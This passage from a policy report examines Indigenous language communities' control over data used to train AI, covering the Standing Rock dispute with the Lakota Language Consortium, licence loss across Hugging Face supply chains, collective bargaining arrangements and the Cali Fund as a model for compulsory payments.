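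In May 2022 the tribal council banished the consortium and Meya from its land. The vote was unanimous, according to *Standing Rock Sioux Tribal Council banishes Lakota Language Consortium*, and Schafer reports that the ban covered Ullrich too. In October 2024 the council resolved to sue for the recordings and anything made from them, and it later filed the suit in its own tribal court.

The Lakota Language Consortium has a serious defence. Its *Motion to Dismiss* (2026) points out that speakers signed releases and were paid, at up to $50 an hour according to the tribe's complaint. The tribe relies partly on a 2015 tribal code that restricts the sale of "cultural resources", which can include oral history and the language itself. The consortium's lawyers argue that if the code covers these recordings, no member could sell a traditional story or dub a film into Lakota without the council's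 permission. They also say that the contract claims are too old under the tribe's six-year limit, but the tribe says the limit does not apply to its own claims. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

The argument about individual members is strong, because a council that owned every story its members told would have far too much power over them. But the releases are weak evidence that speakers agreed to everything that followed. One release from 2007 gives "unrestricted permission" to copyright, use and publish the recordings in any future format, even in distorted form. That seems to permit cloning the speaker's voice, which hardly anyone was thinking about then.

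Lakota people are divided as well. The Oglala Sioux Tribe at Pine Ridge has supported the consortium, which works with three schools there, and by late 2024 most of the consortium's board was Native. Some of the disagreement is about the language itself. Cala's *In Lakota Nation, people are asking* describes a long argument over whether a standard spelling makes Lakota easier to learn or displaces other ways of writing and speaking it.

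The consortium also applied pressure. In 2023 its leaders asked South Dakota's education authorities to act against Ray Taken Alive and his wife, a school principal, accusing them of a campaign of defamation. The couple could have lost their teaching licences. Nine tribes wrote in support of the couple, who kept their licences. Because the consortium held the copyright and the recordings, it also had its own penalties to use against Taken Alive, a speaker's grandson.

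Banishment got some results. In October 2022, five months after the vote, the consortium sent the tribe 12 recordings with a free and irrevocable licence to use them. It has also said it plans to move its language data to archives owned by the tribes. The ban probably helped, since the earlier private request had failed. The consortium, however, presents the transfer as a way to widen access. The ban did not transfer any copyright or take any books off sale. In a radio documentary transcribed by Podchaser, a family member complains, "They're still selling my grandmother's sentences". *Speaking Authorship* argues that the consortium, which has received millions of dollars in federal grants, still has great influence over Lakota beyond Standing Rock.

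Exclusion also burdens the people who impose it, because a school that gives up the consortium's textbooks has to replace them. Sitting Bull College, on the reservation, is now making its own materials, and the tribe wants Lakota or Dakota to be its citizens' first language by 2045.

### When a breach still pays

Earlier, a breach was profitable if the gain *g* was more than *p*(*F* + *V*), where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* the penalty and *V* the value of future access. Whisper exposes a gap in that formula. Detection was certain, because OpenAI published the number of hours, but nobody could make the company pay. So let *q* be the chance that a community which has detected a breach can actually collect the penalty. A breach then pays when

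*g* > *p*(*qF* + *V*).

In an invented example, a university lab and a large company each gain $100,000 by training models on recordings in breach of a community's rules.

| | University lab | Company that has already scraped |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the breach, *g* | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of detection, *p* | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance of collecting the penalty, *q* | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Penalty, *F* | 40 | 1,000 |
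| Value of future access, *V* | 300 | 0 |
| Expected cost, *p*(*qF* + *V*) | 160 | 20 |
| Does the breach pay? | No | Yes |

The lab faces a much smaller penalty than the company and has an even chance of escaping notice, yet it has more reason to obey. Nearly all of that reason comes from *V*, because its researchers want to return next year, record more elders and publish with local colleagues. If future access were not at stake, their expected cost would be only 10. Even with perfect detection, the company's penalty would have to exceed 5,000 to make the breach unprofitable.

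A community can ask privately, criticise in public, cut off access or refuse future work, but these responses work mainly when the other side wants to keep the relationship. The Lakota consortium needed speakers, schools and grants, so Standing Rock could put pressure on it. If a company has already scraped the community's data, the remaining options are to seek payment or have the data removed, and both depend on courts and regulators.

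An order to delete the model takes away future profits, but its effect depends heavily on timing. A developer that gets the order a month after release loses most of what it spent on training, while after many years the model may already be obsolete. Clarifai, which deleted without being ordered to, confirmed its deletions twelve years after it got the photos.

A company that has scraped all the available data might still want something from speakers. For example, Whisper's error rate on Māori gave OpenAI a reason to seek better recordings. Companies have less reason to seek better Māori text, since the main chatbots already write standard Māori well.

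Large customers may have more influence over AI companies than speakers. Suppose New Zealand's schools and ministries bought AI services only from companies that disclosed where their Māori data came from, and the company in the table expected to earn 200 from those contracts. Losing them would raise the cost of its breach from 20 to 220, so the breach would no longer be profitable. Te Hiku Media can't impose that rule by itself, but a government could through its ordinary purchasing, without a new law on data sovereignty.

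## Where does community control fail as models and users multiply?

A language community usually has only its data to bargain with, whereas a government can put pressure on an AI company by buying its services in bulk. As developers train on more of the web, the community's share of the training data shrinks.

### Leverage

Māori made up only 0.2% of Whisper's training audio. If speakers could have withdrawn all of it before training, Whisper would have covered 96 languages instead of 97, and few of OpenAI's customers would have noticed.

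Its Māori would have been far worse, though, so a developer that wants to sell Māori transcription has some reason to pay for an archive. The most it will pay is about

*R*₁ − *R*₀,

where *R*₁ is what it expects to earn from the language with the archive and *R*₀ what it expects to earn with the best alternative. Suppose a company expects $600,000 a year with the archive and $500,000 with audio from the web. It will pay up to $100,000 a year. If better web audio raises the second figure to $580,000, the archive is worth only $20,000 to the company, although the recordings are as good as ever. For a language with 5,000 speakers, both figures may be close to zero.

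Speakers of many languages would struggle to withdraw their data together. The 96 languages other than English made up about 17% of Whisper's training audio, and losing all of it would have mattered to OpenAI. But those languages include Spanish and German, whose speakers have little reason to join a boycott and no organisation that could call one.

### Substitution

*R*₀ keeps rising because developers have many ways to train a model on a language without its archive. They can scrape text and speech, translate English material by machine, generate synthetic examples, or use data from a related language. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) describes how researchers transfer what a model learned from languages with plenty of data to languages with little. If Māori withheld their recordings, Tahitian or Hawaiian data might fill part of the gap.

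For the Māori language, the substitutes for community-controlled tools are already good. The main chatbots of 2026 write standard Māori fluently. For speech recognition, *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato study, found the largest version of Whisper so good that the researchers saw no need to fine-tune it. The study prints only a few examples, and in one, Whisper split *kotahi* (one) into two words and left off the end of the sentence. But Whisper also coped with a long Māori television programme, while MMS, a free recogniser from Meta, garbled much of the same recording. Someone who needs subtitles quickly may well accept Whisper's mistakes.

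African languages vary much more. Marivate reports that GPT-4o averaged 59% on AfroBench, a set of tests in 64 African languages. Newer models probably do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but those 64 languages are among the better-resourced of the continent's 2,144. At least 150 have some kind of speech recogniser, but regional language models cover only 20.

Substitutes are weakest on the details that speakers care about most, such as a local pronunciation or the right way to address an elder. The Waikato researchers use the phrase "ChatGPT reo" for Māori that is correct in form but culturally inauthentic, although they don't measure how common it is. Catching these errors requires someone who knows the language, and such people are scarce. Marivate, of the University of Pretoria and the African lab Lelapa AI, argues that developers can now add languages faster than anyone can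 find qualified people to check the results.

Communities can also bargain with their speakers' judgment of a model's replies. A company can't scrape an elder's opinion of a reply its chatbot wrote yesterday the way it can scrape a Māori website. It could use another model to judge the reply, which is cheaper, but that model may have the same gaps. Speakers may therefore get better terms for their judgment than for their recordings.

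### Loss of licence terms

Even when a community reaches an agreement, its terms can be lost as other people build on the resulting dataset or model. On Hugging Face, each dataset or model can have a licence label, and whoever builds on it chooses a label for the new work. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, followed 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub.

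On the chains where all three items had a recognised licence, permissive licences, which ask for little more than credit, reached the application 95.1% of the time. Every type with stronger conditions did so less than 7% of the time. For example, 15,678 chains began with share-alike terms, which NOODL also has, and only 739 of them ended with such terms. Use restrictions were also usually lost. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has a licence that forbids certain uses, but 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence had dropped its licence.

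Careless developers would produce much the same figures as developers who deliberately remove restrictions. An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), by Jewitt, Li and colleagues, found that about 91% of application licences were permissive. If every developer chose a licence without looking at the model's, permissive terms would still seem to survive about 91% of the time, while other terms would nearly vanish, leaving the next developer as unaware of the restrictions as if someone had removed them on purpose.

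These are also counts of labels, and a missing label isn't always a breach. A programmer can respect a model's terms while putting her own code under a different licence, and copyright in a dataset may not extend to a model trained on it. Developers declare the training data for only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, and nobody knows whether the developers of the rest follow licences more or less closely.

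Licences that communities write themselves may disappear even sooner. Jewitt and colleagues treat the label "other", a natural choice for an unusual licence, as no declared licence. Of the chains that began with a dataset counted as having no declared licence, 88.8% continued to a model with a definite label. A dataset on terms like Te Hiku Media's could easily end up in a model that looks free for any use.

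Even credit is often lost as datasets are used to build models and models are used to build applications. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined permissively licensed datasets and models that came with complete licence texts and copyright notices. Only 27.59% of models kept the dataset's notice, and only 5.75% of applications kept the model's. A community that asked only to be named in the finished product would usually not get even that. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about 2 million models, found that licence terms also tend to loosen when one model is adapted into another, even where the original licence may forbid it.

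Better tools could prevent some of this. In the *Permissive-Washing* audit, 74.2% of applications had both a licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 2.3% of datasets. Software developers have long had programs that warn them about licence conflicts, but no such program yet tracks licences from a dataset through a model into an application. The 2025 audit included a prototype that could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications, so most of those conflicts were avoidable. Warnings would help careless developers comply but wouldn't stop anyone determined to ignore a licence.

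### Conflicting norms

Even if every licence stayed in force, one chatbot would have to serve communities that disagree. Suppose 300 communities could each veto 1% of the questions people ask it. If the vetoes fell independently, the chatbot could answer only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of questions. Real vetoes would overlap heavily, because most would concern a people's own stories and ancestors, so the chatbot could answer far more than that. But each new veto could only reduce what it may say. Majority voting would instead give small communities too little power, since a people of 5,000 would never win a vote on its own.

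A developer could instead apply each community's rules only when someone writes in its language. But anyone could then get around the rule about winter stories by asking for them in English in July. Asking users which people they belong to would prevent this when they answer honestly, but it would also give the company a list of its customers' ethnic origins.

Some disagreements are about facts, such as which iwi has authority over the Auckland waterfront. Presenting every claim in a chatbot's answer seems neutral to an outsider, but to Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei, which claims sole authority, it implies that the other claims have merit.

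A separate chatbot for each community would avoid many of these conflicts, because each community could write its own instructions or train its own version, but someone in each community would have to run the chatbot.

### Too few stewards and too many contracts

Giving each of Africa's 2,144 languages a grant the size of Te Hiku Media's, about NZ$1.9 million a year, would cost about NZ$4 billion a year. Most communities could manage with much less, since an archive that only decides on requests might need just one part-time employee. But a community that wants its own tools needs an engineer for as long as it uses them. The Waikato researchers found that code could stop working within a few months because the software it relied on had changed.

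Expertise and time are scarce, as well as money. Marivate points out that few computational linguists know any particular small language well, and that fair arrangements take time and trust to build. Outside institutions also ask speakers for long hours of labelling and checking without paying them properly or giving them a say in the resulting models.

More developers mean more negotiations. If 300 communities each deal with 50 developers, they need 300 × 50 = 15,000 agreements. If they all use one intermediary, which signs once with each community and once with each developer, the total is 300 + 50 = 350. At 20 hours per agreement, a community's own work falls from 1,000 hours, more than half a working year, to 20.

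But this only counts contracts, and most of the difficulty is in agreeing on terms. If all 300 communities keep their own conditions, each developer still has to understand 300 sets. The saving depends on communities accepting a few common options, and a community with unusual customs may find none that suits it.

### The dilemma of refusal

A community that dislikes the available terms can refuse to take part. One reason to refuse, according to the Waikato study, is that models that reproduce a language without its people's oversight displace the authority of those who protected it. Te Hiku took a similar view when it refused Lionbridge. Refusal is also easier to reverse than consent, because a community that refuses can agree later, but nobody can recall every copy of a model once a developer has published it.

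Speakers also have good reasons to share their language data. Only a few companies can put a tool on everybody's phone, which mattered to Kevin Scannell when he faced the same choice with Irish. The African communities that Melissa Omino works with want to share, but on fairer terms. Waiting does harm too, because children grow up using whatever language their phones support. Marivate borrows the phrase "language data flaring" from the researcher Ife Adebara, who compares neglected African language material to the gas that oil companies burn off as waste. Much of this material is in paper archives or formats that people can't easily use.

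How much refusal costs depends on the substitutes.

| | Good substitutes exist | No good substitute exists |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusal to speakers | Small, because they get a fairly good tool anyway | Large, because they may get no tool at all |
| What refusal achieves | Keeps the archive private but doesn't stop the model | Keeps the language out of the model, and gives the community bargaining power if a company wants the market |

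Māori is close to the first column, and most African languages are in the second. Refusal is therefore most effective for the speakers who have the most to lose, and even then it works only if a company wants them as customers.

A community can set different terms for different parts of its language data. It could release everyday sentences that volunteers read aloud, keep elders' stories private and insist on testing the finished tool. This seems better than a complete refusal for a language with no tools and few remaining fluent speakers. But it would be a poor choice for a people that mainly fears surveillance, because everyday sentences are enough to train a speech recogniser.

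### Federations, shared hosts and an incubator

Garrido-Merchán sees nested institutions, the last of Ostrom's principles, as the way to scale up a local commons. Cox and colleagues found little field evidence for them. Each version of these institutions also takes some power away from the communities it is meant to help.

| Arrangement | What it can restore | What local bodies give up |
|---|---|---|
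| Federation of communities | Bargaining power, with far fewer contracts | The freedom to make their own deals |
| Shared host | Servers, technical staff and access records | Physical possession of the data, and some say over the rules for access |
| New Commons Incubator | Skills and contacts | Nothing formal, though funders may influence what they propose |
| Compulsory payment fund | Income without tracing each use or negotiating with each company | Control over the price, and perhaps the right to refuse |

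A federation has to stop its members from leaving. Suppose ten communities with closely related languages agree to charge $50,000 each. A developer could offer one of them $100,000 to sell separately, then use its recordings to improve the model in the other nine languages. The community that accepts would double its income, while the others would lose most of their bargaining power. Each of the ten is tempted to accept such an offer, much as each of Hardin's herders is tempted to add animals to a shared pasture.

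Garrido-Merchán describes two legal forms a federation might take. In a data trust, a trustee manages the pooled data and has a legal duty to act in the interests of the people it concerns. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation, much as they would a credit union. Communities in a cooperative can vote out a manager who sells the data too cheaply, but in a trust they may have to go to court.

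Shared hosts help communities that lack the capacity to host their own data. Mozilla Data Collective hosts datasets from many countries, and Māori organisations have been preparing their own storage network. A community that uses the Māori network gives up less control than one that uses Mozilla Data Collective, because it can raise disagreements with the host at a tribal meeting.

Federated learning lets communities train a shared model without giving a host their recordings. The host sends a copy of the model to each archive, which trains it locally and returns only the changes to the weights. The host averages these changes and repeats the process. The changes can still reveal something about the recordings, and every archive needs a suitable computer. Because the finished model combines contributions from all the archives, one community can't easily withdraw its own or decide alone what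 people use the model for.

In 2026 the GovLab, a research centre in New York, joined Microsoft and UNESCO to launch the New Commons Incubator, which helps Indigenous groups set up shared collections of language and cultural data. According to The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*, teams meet in person and then get six months of workshops, individual clinics and mentoring. At the end they present proposals to possible funders.

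The incubator could help a group that has recordings but has never written a licence or a budget. It doesn't give communities collective bargaining power, and a team with a good proposal still has to win funding before it can pay salaries. Microsoft also develops and sells AI, so teams should get independent advice before they negotiate with it or its competitors. An incubator is more like a training course than a nested institution, though its graduates might later build such an institution.

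### The Cali Fund

Countries in the UN's biodiversity convention have tried to solve a similar problem through a fund. Laboratories publish the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes in open databases, and companies use them to develop drugs, cosmetics and crops. Tracing each product back to a sequence and then to a community would be very difficult. The Cali Fund, which began operating in February 2025, avoids the need for tracing by asking companies for a share of their income.

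Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), a company in a sector that benefits from sequence data should contribute if it exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Companies that do not use the data, directly or indirectly, are exempt. The suggested rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, so a company with $10 million in profit on $100 million in revenue would pay $100,000 either way. At least half of the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities, where national law and circumstances allow.

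The Cali Fund's designers said it might raise $1 billion a year. By the end of 2025 it had received $1,000, from one company, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). By 20 October 2026 it had received a total of $7,085, from three companies, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Two other companies had pledged another $3,571.

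Payment is voluntary, which explains much of the shortfall. Juliette Landry, of the French think tank IDDRI, said a company may ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. The convention invites governments to create incentives, but Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had passed or was discussing a law to do so. Companies also want safeguards on spending and assurance that they won't have to pay again under national rules. The drug industry's international federation objects to the design, saying it overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies use the data. Landry cautions that the small total doesn't yet prove that the mechanism has failed.

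Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that the fund was still almost empty when the convention's members met in Yerevan in October 2026. A draft decision from that meeting, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would let the fund pay out before the end of the next conference, in 2028, only if it reached $150 million, which is more than 21,000 times what it had received.

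Communities would give up some control even if the money arrived. National governments run the fund through their conference and a steering committee, and some of the communities' share may pass through government authorities. A company that pays gets a certificate exempting it from further monetary claims under the scheme for that year, so a community can't hold out for a higher price. Under the 2024 decision, databases should also ask contributors to state that their data has no restrictions on sharing. In Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), the CBD Alliance warns that the scheme must not become a way to commercialise genetic resources without prior informed consent. The alliance also wants Indigenous peoples to have a real say in how others generate and use the data.

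A similar fund for language data could help communities whose text is already online, because they would not have to prove that a particular company copied it. At the same rate, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would owe $10 million a year. But governments would have to make the payment compulsory, and it should not replace consent for private archives. The Cali rules generally exclude sequence data from material supplied under agreed terms, unless those terms allow free release. A language fund with the same exception could pay for text that developers have already scraped, while elders kept the right to refuse access to their recordings. The fund would still not give communities any say in what the models output.
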